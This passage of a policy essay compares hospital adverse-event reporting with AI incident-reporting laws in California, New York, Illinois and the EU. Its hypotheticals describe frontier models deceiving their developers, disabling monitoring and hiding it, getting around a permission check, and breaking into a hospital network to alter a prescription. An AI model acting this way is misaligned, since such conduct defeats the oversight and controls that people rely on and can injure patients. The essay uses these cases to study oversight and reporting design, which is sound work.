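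Suppose that 40 in 100 patients with a certain infection die even if doctors treat them promptly, and 60 in 100 die if an AI system's wrong output delays treatment. If 100 patients suffer the delay, it accounts for 20 of the 60 deaths. Nobody can tell which 20, so the chance that the delay made the difference is one in three for each death. Considering only the causal wording, the definitions would give these results:

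| Wording | Question about each death | Deaths reportable |
|---|---|---|
| "Associated with" | Did the error play a part in the care that preceded the death? | All 60 |
| "Resulting from" | Did the error cause the death? | Unclear, because nobody can show it for any one patient |
| Sentinel event exclusion | Was the illness the main cause? | Possibly none |
| "Reasonable likelihood", in the EU AI Act | Is a one-in-three chance of a link enough? | Probably all 60 |
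| "More probable", in the EU draft | Is the chance above one in two? | None |

Under the strictest wording, the provider would not have to report any deaths, even though its software's errors had caused 20. Only someone with all 60 cases could see the pattern, and the regulator would have received none.

The Forum's looser phrase also leaves room for dispute, because the general definition of "serious" covers an event "resulting in death or contributing to patient harm". A hospital could accept that a medication error was associated with a death but deny that the death resulted from it, and so argue that the event was not serious.

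### A doctor who trusts a wrong scan reading

Suppose a hospital uses AI software to check head scans for bleeding. A patient comes in after a fall, the software marks her scan as clear, and the emergency doctor sends her home without waiting for a radiologist. In fact she has a slow bleed. She returns unconscious the next day, needs surgery and permanently loses the use of one hand.

The closest entry on the Forum's list covers harm associated with a medical device that "is used or functions other than as intended". The hospital could argue that the software functioned as intended, since no such software finds every bleed. If the manufacturer claims that it detects 95 in 100, an occasional miss is arguably normal. The doctor may have misused the software by not waiting for the radiologist, but only if the instructions required a second reading. The surgery meets the severity test, so the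 remaining question is preventability. If the hospital's rules allowed doctors to discharge patients based on the software's result alone, it could claim that nobody departed from accepted practice.

Under the Joint Commission's current definition, the patient's useless hand counts as permanent harm, and nobody has to consider whether it was preventable. The hospital's best argument is that the bleed caused most of the damage. That argument would be weak if prompt surgery would have saved the hand, but finding that out requires an expert review, which the Commission expects in borderline cases anyway.

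The case is almost the same as the misread medical image that the European Commission's draft gives as an example of indirect causation. But software that looks for bleeding in head scans is almost certainly a medical device, and Article 73 of the AI Act requires reports on those only for breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, so the provider would not report this injury under the Act. It would instead have to check the medical device rules, whose definition of an incident includes user errors caused by a device's ergonomic features, such as a confusing screen.

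The draft's test of causation would still apply to similar mistakes with software that is not a medical device. The test covers intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse but excludes incidents due to "unexpected errors" by users, a limit that the Act's definition does not contain. If the instructions told the doctor to wait for a radiologist, the provider could call her decision an unexpected error. A regulator could reply that the misuse was foreseeable because busy doctors often defer to software. Because the provider writes the instructions, it could strengthen its excuse by adding warnings that few users can follow in practice.

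California's law would not cover the injury even if the software ran on a frontier model, because a wrong reading is not a loss of control and one injured patient is far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe.

California's causal wording matters more when a criminal's actions come between the developer's failure and the harm. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), unauthorised access to a model's weights counts if it "results in" death or bodily injury. Suppose a gang steals the weights and uses the model to shut down a hospital's network, and a patient dies because staff cannot look up her allergies. The developer could argue that the attack on the hospital, not the theft, caused the death. The EU's "directly or indirectly" would make that argument much harder, and California could fix this by adding the same words.

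### California's exclusion for evaluations

A model's deception of its developer is a critical safety incident in California only if it happens outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The first condition is useful because developers deliberately test models in situations meant to elicit deception. Without the exclusion, the developers that tested most thoroughly would have the most to report, and some would probably test less.

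To decide whether a case is reportable, a developer has to make several judgements:

- **Whether the model deceived anyone.** A false account of its own work could be a deceptive technique or an ordinary mistake, and the developer may have only the model's written reasoning to go on.
- **Whether the test was designed to elicit "this behavior".** Those words refer to deception aimed at the developer's controls. If the developer was testing a model's skill at hacking and it disabled the monitoring software and hid the fact, the exclusion should not apply. But the developer could say that all its safety tests look for deception.
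- **Whether the risk increased, and compared with what.** The developer might argue that the model was always this dangerous and that the incident merely revealed it. The word "demonstrates" suggests that evidence of a higher risk than the developer had assumed is enough, though the statute does not make this clear.
- **Whether the increase was "material".** Suppose the developer's estimate of a catastrophe rises from 1 in 100,000 a year to 3 in 100,000. The risk has tripled but is still remote, and the law does not specify whether to look at the ratio or the difference. Nor can anyone estimate such risks precisely enough to settle the matter.

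The developer makes these judgements about its own product, and a decision not to report leaves the state nothing to examine. The law requires a report to explain why an incident qualifies, but developers need not record their reasons for deciding that an incident does not. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. If developers had to file a short statement each time they relied on an exclusion, this prohibition could apply to those statements.

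The exclusions from "catastrophic risk" raise similar problems. If terrorists use a model's advice to make a chemical weapon, the developer can point out that the information was available "in a substantially similar form" elsewhere. But if a textbook describes each step without explaining what to do when one goes wrong, the developer has to decide whether that is similar enough. By contrast, the exclusion for harm that a model causes together with other software adds almost nothing, because it applies only if the model "did not materially contribute" and the main definition already requires a material contribution.

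### Exclusions that prevent double reporting

EU lawmakers wrote some exclusions to spare companies from reporting the same incident twice. These exclusions are easier to apply than a risk test, but they can leave gaps if the two reporting duties don't match. One exclusion limits some providers' reports under Article 73 to breaches of fundamental-rights obligations. The Commission's draft applies this limit to AI for critical infrastructure in general, because operators of power and water networks must report disruptions under other laws.

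Under the draft, a provider would have to report software that cut power mainly to poor districts, since that is discrimination. If the same software wrecked a substation, the provider apparently would not have to report it under Article 73. The network's operator would report the power cut but might not know that the software was at fault, and the provider may have no duty to report under the other laws. A safer exclusion would apply only when someone has reported the incident elsewhere and identified the AI system in that report.

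### Which qualifiers belong in the trigger

A reporting trigger should include a qualifier only if the organisation can apply it soon after discovering the event, using facts that an outsider can check later. Preventability, fault and the main cause of a death fail this test because they are what an investigation is meant to establish. An organisation that must settle them before reporting has to investigate itself first, and its conclusions determine whether anyone else hears about the event.

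The trigger still needs some causal link. Suppose software ranks an ambulance service's emergency calls, and 400 of the callers die in a year. In 40 of those cases the software ranked the call too low and the dispatcher followed it. Experts later find that a faster ambulance would probably have saved 12 of the 40, and that the provider could have prevented the error in five of those. The number of reports depends on the qualifier:

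| Trigger in this hypothetical | Reports |
|---|---|
| The caller died after the service used the software | 400 |
| Someone acted on a wrong output and the caller died | 40 |
| The wrong output probably caused the death | 12 |
| The wrong output probably caused the death and the provider could have prevented it | 5 |

The first trigger would overwhelm the regulator with reports of deaths unrelated to the software. The second is the best choice, because the call records would show the ranking, the dispatcher's response and the death. The last two depend on expert opinion, and the provider would choose the experts.

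California's exclusion for evaluations could also depend on facts that an inspector could check. It could apply only if the developer had a written plan, dated before the test, that named deception as the behaviour it was trying to elicit, and only if the model stayed inside the test environment. The "materially increased" test could move from the reporting trigger to the investigation, but the trigger would then need a factual substitute, such as a model disabling or evading a named safeguard. Otherwise developers would have to report every trivial falsehood.

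Dropping the other qualifiers would make companies spend time on reports that led to no action, and some would suffer bad publicity over deaths they could not have prevented. With the second trigger, 28 of the 40 reports would concern deaths that the software probably did not cause. Another seven would concern deaths that it probably did cause, but through errors that the provider could not have prevented. The Commission's draft justifies its focus on serious incidents by the need to filter out reports that would not require authorities to act.

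A law can reduce that burden by requiring only a one-page report of each event at first and letting the regulator choose which events warrant an investigation. Critics of the Never Events framework complained that it required a full investigation of every listed event, which took staff away from problems where they could have learned more. The law could also state that a report is not an admission of fault, and give reportable events a neutral name, such as "Priority Safety Events", which NHS England has suggested for its own list.

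## Deciding who classifies an event and who checks

Organisations are the first to classify their own events, so clear wording doesn't help if nobody there recognises an event, or if they recognise it but don't report it. The best evidence of how often this happens comes from US hospitals. The Office of Inspector General at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) has twice had doctors review patients' medical records for harm, then checked what the hospitals had recorded and reported.

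### Harm in the medical records

HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) describes the first review, which OIG published in 2010. OIG took a random sample of 780 Medicare patients from the roughly one million who left hospital in October 2008. Nurses and medical coders screened the records for signs of harm, such as a second hospital stay within 30 days. Doctors then read the 420 flagged cases and found 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient, whether or not anyone had made a mistake. About 27 percent of the patients sampled suffered at least one such event. For half of those harmed, the harm prolonged their stay, disabled them permanently, required life-saving treatment or contributed to their death. The other half needed treatment but recovered.

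HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals* (2022) repeated the review with 770 patients who left hospital in October 2018, and found that 25 percent had been harmed. The doctors judged 43 percent of the events preventable. The small drop from the earlier rate probably means little, because HHS OIG's *Adverse Events* (2025) warns that the method and the Medicare population changed between the two reviews.

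After each review, OIG asked the hospitals whether they had recorded the events in their own systems.

| | Left hospital in October 2008 | Left hospital in October 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the sample | 780 | 770 |
| Share of patients harmed | 27% | 25% |
| Harm events the doctors found | 302 | 299 |
| Events the hospitals answered for | 293 | 266 |
| Events the hospitals had recorded | 40 (14%) | 94 (35%) |

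Hospitals definitely missed 49 percent of the events among the 2018 patients, and OIG could not tell whether they had caught another 16 percent, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. The improvement since 2008 may owe more to software and record checks than to staff. OIG's first survey asked about incident reporting systems, while the second also counted other kinds of surveillance. Of the events that hospitals captured, medical record reviews picked up 54 percent and real-time monitoring picked up 40 percent.

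Hospital staff had reported only two of the 18 events in the first sample that ended in death or permanent disability, and none of the five that were on the National Quality Forum's list. Hospitals were no better at capturing severe events in the second sample, although the Institute of Medicine had expected deaths and severe injuries to be easy to identify.

### The share of reportable events that reached a state

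Most of the harm that the doctors found was outside any reporting duty, so a hospital that didn't report it usually broke no rule. To find out how often hospitals did break the rules, HHS OIG's *Few Adverse Events in Hospitals Were Reported to State Adverse Event Reporting* (2012) compared the 293 events from 2008 with each state's requirements. Twenty-five states and the District of Columbia had reporting systems at the time. An estimated 60 percent of the events happened there, but only 12 percent of all events, or 35 in the sample, met the state's criteria.

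Hospitals had reported three of the 35 reportable events, or 8.6 percent. *Most hospital adverse events not reported to state systems* (O'Reilly, 2012) gives the figure as 8 percent, which may come from OIG's rounded national estimates that 12 percent of all events were reportable and that hospitals reported 1 percent of all events.

Both figures are imprecise. If the 35 events were a simple random sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 23 percent, and the real uncertainty is probably greater because some of the events happened in the same hospitals. All the events involved Medicare patients in a single month. The doctors had the whole record and knew how each case had ended, so a nurse on the ward might reasonably have judged some of the events differently.

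Pennsylvania also accounts for 21 of the 35 events in the sample and all three of the reports. It required hospitals to report every event, however minor. In the other states, which mostly had narrower rules, hospitals reported none of the 14 reportable events. Fourteen events are too few to show that narrow rules work worse, but they don't support the idea that hospitals comply better when they must report only the most serious events.

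The three events that hospitals reported were an allergic reaction, a fall and a pressure injury, and all three patients recovered. Hospital safety campaigns commonly target these types of harm. Six of the 32 unreported events contributed to a patient's death. In one of those six, staff managed the patient's insulin so badly that the patient fell into a coma.

### Unrecognised, undetected or withheld

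For 31 of the 32 unreported events, the hospital had no internal record that staff had recognised an event. In the other case, staff at a Maryland hospital recorded excessive bleeding internally, but the hospital did not report it to the state. HHS OIG therefore concluded that hospitals mostly failed to identify events, and much less often neglected to report events they knew about.

In many of the cases that staff "failed to identify", they had treated the patient for the harm, sometimes with life-sustaining equipment, so they knew about the condition but did not think of it as a reportable event. Hospital administrators gave HHS OIG similar explanations for the wider sample. They thought staff had not considered 62 percent of all the events reportable, often because there was no obvious error or because the harm was a known side effect. Another 25 percent were of types that staff usually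 reported but this time had not, perhaps because they were busy or assumed that a colleague would do it. Only 5 percent of events went unreported because the symptoms became apparent after the patient had gone home.

The instructions staff had received may explain some of this. Administrators at the 34 hospitals OIG interviewed said they wanted staff to report any harm, but none of those hospitals kept a list of events that staff had to report. Staff did better with types of harm they had trained for. OIG says staff reported every fall in the sample, although its table of state-reportable events includes one fall in Indiana that nobody recorded. But they reported only one of 17 events involving catheters. OIG recommended giving hospitals a list of potentially reportable events as a teaching aid.

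Hospitals gave similar reasons ten years later. According to TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported*, staff had not considered 46 percent of the missed events to be harm, and could not distinguish another 20 percent from the patient's underlying disease. Recording the event was not standard practice in 16 percent of cases, and the hospital's systems should have caught it in 8 percent.

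Hospitals also failed to report events that they had recorded. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) looked only at the 94 events from 2018 that were in the hospitals' own systems. Hospitals should have reported 15 of these to a state, to a federal system that tracks infections, or to both, but they reported only five. States received only one of the eight reports they should have. Of the seven events not reported to states, two contributed to deaths and two caused permanent harm.

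Some of these failures were disputes about classification. One hospital did not report a gut infection because it believed the patient had arrived with it, but OIG's reviewers found that it had developed more than three days after admission. In other cases the hospital could not tell whether it had filed a report, and OIG counted an answer of "don't know" as a failure to report. These cases are few, but they weaken the 2012 conclusion because hospitals can recognise an event and still not report it.

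These studies cannot show how often hospitals deliberately withheld reports. The explanations came from the hospitals, and an administrator would rather admit to confusion than to concealment. A hospital that wanted to hide an event from the state would also have reason to keep it out of its own system. Even so, confusion and habit are enough to explain most of the gap. An AI company could have the same problem without any bad faith. If an engineer sees a model get around a permission check and files it as a software bug, the company's lawyers may never learn that there was an event to classify.

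### Reporting first and confirming later

In England's Never Events scheme, hospitals must label even doubtful incidents as Never Events, and NHS England then checks them against the official list, which leaves less to the hospital's first judgement. By 21 April 2026, hospitals had labelled 416 incidents from the previous financial year as Never Events (NHS England, 2026). Only 13, about 3 percent, did not appear to meet the definition, and NHS England asked the hospitals to review them. So requiring hospitals to report doubtful incidents has not produced many irrelevant reports, at least where the list is fairly specific.

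The drawback is that the figures keep changing. In January 2026, NHS England (2026) counted 297 Never Events for April to December 2025. The April edition lists 311 for the same nine months. The counts for April to September are identical in both editions, while December's rose from 20 to 27. Counts can also fall. One children's hospital had three Never Events in the January edition and two in April's, although the later edition covers three more months. NHS England labels all these figures provisional and replaces them with a final report once hospitals have had time to investigate.

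NHS England's check covers only incidents that a hospital has labelled as Never Events. It can detect over-reporting, but a wrong-site operation that the hospital never labelled would not be among the 416 incidents. The 3 percent error rate therefore does not measure how many Never Events go unreported.

An AI law could follow the same order by requiring developers to report *suspected* critical safety incidents. California already lets developers correct their reports, but it also asks them to explain why the incident qualifies, which assumes they have already decided that it does. Because there are only a few frontier developers, a regulator could check every suspected incident itself.

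### How the start of the clock can reward a slow inquiry

Under the AI laws, when the reporting period starts depends on what the developer knows or has decided. California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident, and New York gives them 72 hours from determining that one occurred. Illinois also allows 72 hours, but counts them from when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

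Suppose that on day 1 a developer's monitoring software logs an unauthorised connection from a frontier model to a hospital's network, but nobody reads the log. On day 6 the hospital tells the developer that the model altered a prescription and that the wrong dose injured a patient. On day 30 the developer finishes an internal review and concludes that it had lost control of the model and that this caused the injury.

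| State | When the clock starts | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Day 6, when the developer has grounds for a reasonable belief | Day 9 |
| California | Day 6, if the hospital's message counts as discovery | Day 21 |
| California | Day 30, if discovery means the end of the review | Day 45 |
| New York | Day 30, when the developer determines that an incident occurred | Day 33 |

If the hospital's message counts as discovery, a report would be due later under New York's three-day deadline than under California's 15-day deadline. If the review took until day 90, the New York report would be due on day 93, while the Illinois deadline would still be day 9. A developer could therefore put one part-time engineer on the review and still meet New York's deadline. A court might not accept an obviously slow review, but the state would first have to find out about the incident. The word "aware"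 in the EU's deadlines leaves room for a similar delay.

The Illinois wording is the best of these, but it still favours a developer that doesn't look for incidents. The log entry on day 1 did not start the deadline, because nobody had read it. Similarly, a deadline that runs from discovery would never have started for the 31 reportable events that hospitals had no record of.

A drafter could close part of this gap by treating a developer as knowing whatever its own monitoring has recorded and whatever an outsider has told it in writing. In the example, the Illinois report would then be due by day 9, or sooner if the log entry revealed enough. Because monitoring software produces many false alarms, the rule would need limits, perhaps covering only certain kinds of alert, such as a connection to an outside organisation's network. It would also need a minimum standard for monitoring, or developers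 could avoid the deadline by recording less.

### What an audit would have to examine

Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires independent audits. From 1 January 2028, each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year to examine whether it has complied with the law and how good its internal controls are. Levi and colleagues say the auditor must have technical expertise in frontier model safety and must explain any failure to comply. The developer has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report and send it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

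Whether these audits uncover unreported incidents will depend on what the auditors read. The three bodies that accredit US hospitals told HHS OIG that they focused on how hospitals used information about harm, and would look into how hospitals collected it only if a problem had already emerged. They had accredited 98 percent of the hospitals in the first sample, where staff reported 14 percent of the harm. An auditor of an AI developer could likewise confirm that the developer has a good reporting policy without noticing that its engineers never use it.

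The inspector general found the missing events because its reviewers went back to the original records. An auditor could do the same with an AI developer's logs, but would also need to screen them first, as the reviewers did, and the developer should not choose the search terms. Suppose a developer's systems raise 10,000 alerts in a year, ten of which are reportable incidents. A random sample of 500 alerts has only about a 40 percent chance of including any of the ten. If a search for warning signs, such as disabled monitoring or traffic to unknown servers, narrowed the 10,000 to 400 alerts that included eight of the ten incidents, the auditor could read all 400 and find the eight.

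Reading records takes a lot of work, and the results come late. The 2022 review covered patients from 2018. Regulators may also lose interest in this kind of inspection. In 2025 HHS OIG recommended that government surveyors prioritise the rule requiring hospitals to track and analyse harm. Its report *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* lists that recommendation as closed in November 2025 without being implemented.

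### Reports from outside the company

California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) lets anyone report a critical safety incident confidentially through a portal linked from its page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The page does not give the number of reports received, and the agency's first annual summary is not due until 2027. For now, people outside the agency cannot compare the number of reports with the incidents they know about from the press.

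Large developers also use the portal to submit summaries of how they have assessed catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. They do this every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. Cal OES could check these summaries against the incident reports it receives. If a developer mentioned in a summary that a model had disabled its monitoring during internal work, and the developer had filed no incident report about it, the agency could ask why.

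Healthcare gives some reason to take reports from the public seriously. *Viewpoint*, an article on safety in primary care, cites a survey in which 29 percent of 2,582 patients reported negative effects from hospital care. Physicians reviewed these cases and classified 71 percent as adverse events. A regulator that took reports from the public would still have to weed out those that don't qualify.

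Outsiders can also show that an organisation has failed to report an event. The same article describes a Swedish study of 113 malpractice claims over deaths and serious injuries. Medical officers had reported only 20 percent of these cases to the national health board. US nursing homes failed to report 43 percent of the falls that seriously injured a resident and led to a hospital stay, according to an HHS OIG study published in September 2025. Because these residents went to hospital, another organisation had a record of each injury.

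An AI law could create a similar second record by letting any organisation that a model has harmed or broken into report the incident, and requiring the developer to respond. This would work well for intrusions into other companies' systems, if the victim can tell that an AI model was responsible and who developed it. It would not help with events inside the developer's own systems, such as a model deceiving its developer during routine work.

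Apart from the developer, the most likely source of information about those events is an employee. The Illinois law prohibits developers from retaliating against covered employees who disclose violations of the act, and large developers must set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. California also protects some whistleblowers. But a narrow definition of a reportable incident may also narrow the Illinois protection, because an engineer who discloses an incident that the developer did not have to report may not be disclosing a violation. Drafters could avoid this by protecting anyone who discloses an event they reasonably believe was reportable.

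### What penalties add

Illinois can fine large developers that fail to report a critical safety incident up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. These companies have annual revenue of more than $500 million, so even the higher fine is less than 0.6 percent of a year's revenue.

The chance of getting caught matters as much as the size of the fine. If an unreported incident has a one-in-ten chance of coming to light, a $1 million fine costs the developer $100,000 on average. A developer that expects a report to cost more than that in legal fees and bad publicity would save money by staying silent, if the fine were the only penalty for silence. Raising the chance of detection to one in two would increase the average penalty as much as raising the fine to $5 million. In practice a developer would also fear a scandal, but that also depends on someone discovering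 its silence.

Medicare's experience suggests that penalties don't guarantee reporting. Hospitals can lose part of their Medicare payments if they fail to report certain infections, yet HHS OIG found that they had reported only four of nine such infections that were already in their own systems. Hospitals sometimes misread the criteria, which a larger penalty would not necessarily have corrected.

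### The objection that checks discourage candour

Penalties and audits could make the problem worse if people respond by reporting less or writing less down. There is good evidence that fear has this effect on individual staff. *Systematic review of patient safety incident reporting practices in maternity care* found that a culture of penalising staff who report incidents was a major deterrent to reporting. England abandoned financial penalties for Never Events partly because hospitals thought the fines encouraged blame.

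But people also stay silent for reasons that have little to do with punishment. *Barriers to Incident Reporting by Physicians* surveyed surgeons and surgical trainees and found that a lack of timely feedback and visible action discouraged them from reporting. It had only 39 respondents, about a third of those approached. Lean Blog's *Hospitals Still Miss Half of Patient Harm Events* (2026) similarly argues that the inspector general's findings point to futility more than fear. The findings do give staff reason to think that reports achieve little. Of 48 recorded events for which OIG had enough information, hospitals investigated 17 and made changes after 11. However, OIG questioned hospitals, which are unlikely to volunteer that their staff are afraid of them.

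Protecting people who report has not solved the problem either. A 2005 federal law lets hospitals send reports to patient safety organisations, which analyse them under legal protection. HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025) found that the programme had fallen short in promoting learning and improvement nationally. Confidentiality also makes checking harder. When OIG counted hospitals' voluntary reports, it had to leave out those sent to these organisations because the law protects that information.

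The evidence that penalties discourage reporting mainly concerns employers who punish staff for reporting. The AI laws fine companies, and a company that fears a fine for *failing* to report has a reason to want its engineers to speak up. A fine for the incident itself would have the opposite effect, because the company's own report would incriminate it. To encourage candour, a law should therefore penalise failure to report and false statements, and state plainly that developers will not be fined for reporting an event that turns out not to qualify.

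The company might still blame the engineer for the incident, even if the state does not. Whistleblower protection should cover employees' reports inside the company as well as those to a regulator, since the hospital studies suggest that most events go unreported even inside the hospital.

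## Collecting the events below the threshold

Most safety events do too little harm to cross a severity threshold, and many are not on any list. If the law doesn't require reports of them, the only record is whatever the organisation chooses to keep. Pennsylvania requires hospitals to report harmless events as well as harmful ones, while England runs a largely voluntary national system alongside its short list of Never Events. Both collect very large numbers of reports, but it is less certain how much anyone learns from them.

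### Pennsylvania's two levels

Pennsylvania's *Medical Care Availability and Reduction of Error (MCARE) Act* (2002) sorts clinical events mainly by outcome. A "serious event" results in death, or compromises patient safety and causes an unanticipated injury that needs additional healthcare. An "incident" could have injured the patient but caused no unanticipated injury and required no additional care. When a nurse gives a patient the wrong drug, the error is a serious event if the patient needs treatment for the reaction and an incident if the drug has no effect.

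Hospitals must report both, but the consequences differ:

| | Serious event | Incident |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | The Department of Health, which regulates hospitals, and the Patient Safety Authority, which studies the reports | The Authority only |
| Hospital's deadline | 24 hours after it confirms the event | None in the Act |
| Notice to the patient | In writing, within seven days | None |
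| Penalty for not reporting | Up to $1,000 a day | No daily penalty |
| Investigation inside the hospital | Required | Required |

Staff must report both kinds of event internally within 24 hours. A hospital that told its staff to ignore incidents would break its own safety plan and so violate state law, though the daily penalty would not apply.

The Act lets the Department use reports of serious events to license or correct a hospital, but doesn't give it access to incident reports for those purposes. Plaintiffs cannot obtain either kind of report from the state, though they can still seek the original medical records. This largely follows the Institute of Medicine's advice to separate accountability from learning, except that the Institute wanted reporting at the lower level to be voluntary.

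A second level of reporting limits the information lost when a hospital downgrades an event. In the earlier example, hospitals recorded 40 borderline pressure injuries as less severe, so they disappeared from the state's figures. In Pennsylvania, hospitals would still have to investigate those 40 injuries and report them to the Authority. Hospitals would still have a motive to downgrade the injuries, because the regulator would not see the reports and the patients would not get letters.

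The Act provides one way to challenge such decisions. A health worker can report a serious event to the Authority anonymously, and the Authority can refer the hospital to the Department if the hospital's investigation was inadequate. The Authority received only seven valid anonymous reports in 2025, according to its annual report, Patient Safety Authority (2026).

### What the lower level adds

*Patient Safety in Acute and Ambulatory Care in 2025* (Kepner and Jones, 2026) found that hospitals and other facilities submitted 326,672 reports in 2025. Of these, 96.0 percent were incidents and 4.0 percent were serious events. A law that covered only serious events would have brought in about 13,000 reports.

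Pennsylvania is the only state that requires reports of safety events however minor they are, according to its Patient Safety Authority. Even so, the Authority does not receive reports of all of them, as the federal review of patients from 2008 found.

The totals are also hard to interpret. Reports rose by 3.6 percent in 2025, but the preliminary rate for hospitals fell by 0.5, to 32.0 per 1,000 patient days. Part of the difference may arise because the total counts reports by submission date and the rate uses the event date. Serious events rose by 2.4 percent, while the most harmful of them fell by 5.8 percent. Kepner and Jones warn that changes like these may come from how facilities report rather than from a broader change in safety.

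Officials tend to welcome increases in reporting. Reports rose by 9.5 percent in 2024, and the Betsy Lehman Center's *Pennsylvania's patient safety database tops 300,000 reports, a first in 2024* quotes the Authority's director calling the increase "gratifying" because healthy reporting goes with a culture that takes safety seriously. She may be right, but more accidents would also produce more reports.

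### Disputes over where a serious event begins

Pennsylvania's hospitals have argued for years about which events belong in the upper level. The Patient Safety Authority and Department of Health's *Final Guidance for Acute Healthcare Facility Determinations of Reporting Requirements* (2014) sets out 28 principles and answers 53 letters about the draft.

In seven letters, commenters argued that a serious event must involve an error or be preventable. One warned that hospitals would report less if they had to tell patients about blameless events in writing, because the written notices might prompt lawsuits. The agencies replied that preventability is subjective and changes over time. Hospitals once accepted infections from intravenous lines as an inevitable part of their work, but rates later fell by about 90%. The agencies also thought that limiting the definition to errors would increase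 the legal risk, since every disclosure would then look like an admission of negligence.

Most of the difficulty concerns the word "unanticipated". Eleven comments argued that a complication is anticipated if the patient consented to the risk. On that reading, a hospital could shrink its duty by putting more complications on the consent form. The agencies rejected this and decided that the test is what a reasonably prudent patient would expect. They agreed on the two extremes:

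- Incontinence after removal of the prostate, which happens in half of cases, is anticipated.
- Death during surgery from a reaction to the anaesthetic, which happens in 1 of 100,000 operations, is not.

They could not agree on a cut-off between these, so they left it to each hospital. Suppose two hospitals each perform 1,000 operations with a 5 percent complication rate, and every complication needs further treatment. One hospital treats any complication rarer than 10 percent as unanticipated and reports 50 serious events. The other uses a cut-off of 2 percent and reports none. Both may be following the guidance, if the second hospital told its patients how likely the complication was and recorded doing so.

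The second hospital's 50 cases may not be incidents either. Read literally, the Act's definition of an incident excludes any event that required additional healthcare, so an anticipated injury that needed treatment falls outside both levels. A drafter can avoid this gap by defining the lower level as every safety event that is not in the upper one, regardless of injury or treatment.

Complications of procedures, treatments and tests made up 55.4 percent of Pennsylvania's serious events in 2025. Nearly nine years after the guidance took effect, the Authority's *“CORRECT” Classification and Reporting of a Patient Safety Event* (2024) still found inconsistency "most evident" in how facilities identify serious events. A review of patients who had to return to surgery showed that hospitals needed reminders about the rules on known complications and high-risk patients.

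Other cases depend on how much care the patient needed. The Patient Safety Authority's *Reporting Requirements* page describes two patients whose feeding tubes caused air to leak around a lung. One needed chest tubes, which are clearly additional care. The other had a small leak that staff only monitored. The second case is probably an incident, but a cautious hospital could argue that monitoring was also additional care.

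The guidance blocks some simple ways of lowering an event's classification. An injury that needs treatment is still a serious event even if staff fail to provide the treatment or the patient declines it. An X-ray to rule out an injury does not count as additional care, so staff have no reason to avoid ordering one. An invasive procedure done in error counts as an injury in itself, provided it carried some risk.

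One disagreement was about who would see the report. Eight commenters wanted hospitals to classify suicide attempts that caused no injury as incidents, which only the Authority receives. The agencies kept them as "infrastructure failures", a third category that covers problems such as fires and power failures and is reported to the regulator. The agencies wanted to monitor how well hospitals were protecting patients, which does not depend on whether a particular attempt caused an injury.

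### England's broad channel

Staff and patients in England can record an event in the NHS's Learn from Patient Safety Events service whether or not it led to harm, according to NHS England's *Learn from patient safety events (LFPSE) service*. Never Events are recorded in a separate, older system. NHS England's *Overview of patient safety event recording systems* says that the newer service will eventually replace that system and that it receives about 3 million records a year. That is more than 7,000 records for each of last year's 403 Never Events.

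The service defines an incident as something unexpected or unintended, including a failure to act, that harmed or could have harmed someone receiving healthcare. It received 829,300 records of all kinds between January and March 2026, according to NHS England's *Patient Safety Event Data Quarterly Publication* (2026). Staff had graded the physical harm in 739,846 of the incidents:

| Highest level of physical harm | Incidents | Share |
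|---|---|---|
| None | 473,479 | 64% |
| Low | 223,409 | 30.2% |
| Moderate | 35,221 | 4.76% |
| Severe | 3,611 | 0.49% |
| Fatal | 4,126 | 0.56% |

A threshold at severe harm would have kept about 1 percent of these. The table also shows that the grading is uncertain. It has fewer severe injuries than deaths, whereas the Institute of Medicine's triangle would predict more. Staff may be recording deaths more thoroughly, or grading an incident as fatal when the patient died for another reason.

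NHS England does not treat the counts as a measure of safety. Recording is voluntary for most events, and a low rate may only mean that staff record little. Acute trusts, which run general hospitals, recorded between 9 and 124 incidents per 1,000 bed days, but this does not show that one trust is fourteen times more dangerous than another. All 205 NHS trusts reported incidents that quarter, but only 9.2 percent of GP practices and 12.2 percent of pharmacies did, so the database mostly covers hospital care.

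A country can keep a short list of reportable events and collect others through a broad voluntary channel, so an event removed from the list can still enter the national record. But voluntary reporting is weakest where organisations are not in the habit of doing it. An AI law that relied on it might produce many reports from one developer and none from another.

### What anyone learns from the reports

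The clearest examples of learning from harmless events come from small, local schemes. In an anonymous scheme in North American general practices, staff reported 632 near misses and the practices launched 32 improvement projects. That is about one project for every 20 reports, a far higher rate than a national database could support.

The Patient Safety Authority describes a similar change at a Philadelphia hospital. Staff in the intensive care nursery often skipped barcode checks on medicines because scanning disturbed the babies. The hospital attached the barcodes to ankle tethers that staff could scan outside the blankets, and the checks then prevented two medication errors. The unsafe habit was worth fixing before it hurt anyone. The Authority does not say whether a formal report prompted the change.

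State and national bodies mostly turn reports into advice. In 2025, the Patient Safety Authority published analyses of falls around the time of discharge and of drug mix-ups, along with newsletter articles on problems such as tourniquets left on by mistake. These publications show that people study some of the reports, but not whether hospitals changed anything or patients became safer.

Critics think the volume of reports itself gets in the way of learning from them. *The problem with incident reporting* argues that healthcare has built systems for gathering data and neglected investigation: "we collect too much and do too little". *Learning from incidents in healthcare* (2016) describes local and national systems as overwhelmed and recommends focusing them on learning within each organisation. An essay on the medical blog KevinMD (2009) complained that some hospitals did not even pass the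 reports to their managers.

Those are expert opinions and do not establish what share of reports goes unread. In *What to do with healthcare Incident Reporting Systems*, Pronovost argues that the reports cannot be used to measure error rates, compare organisations or track changes over time, mainly because voluntary reporting is biased. He still thinks they can give an organisation valuable insight into how and why patients are harmed.

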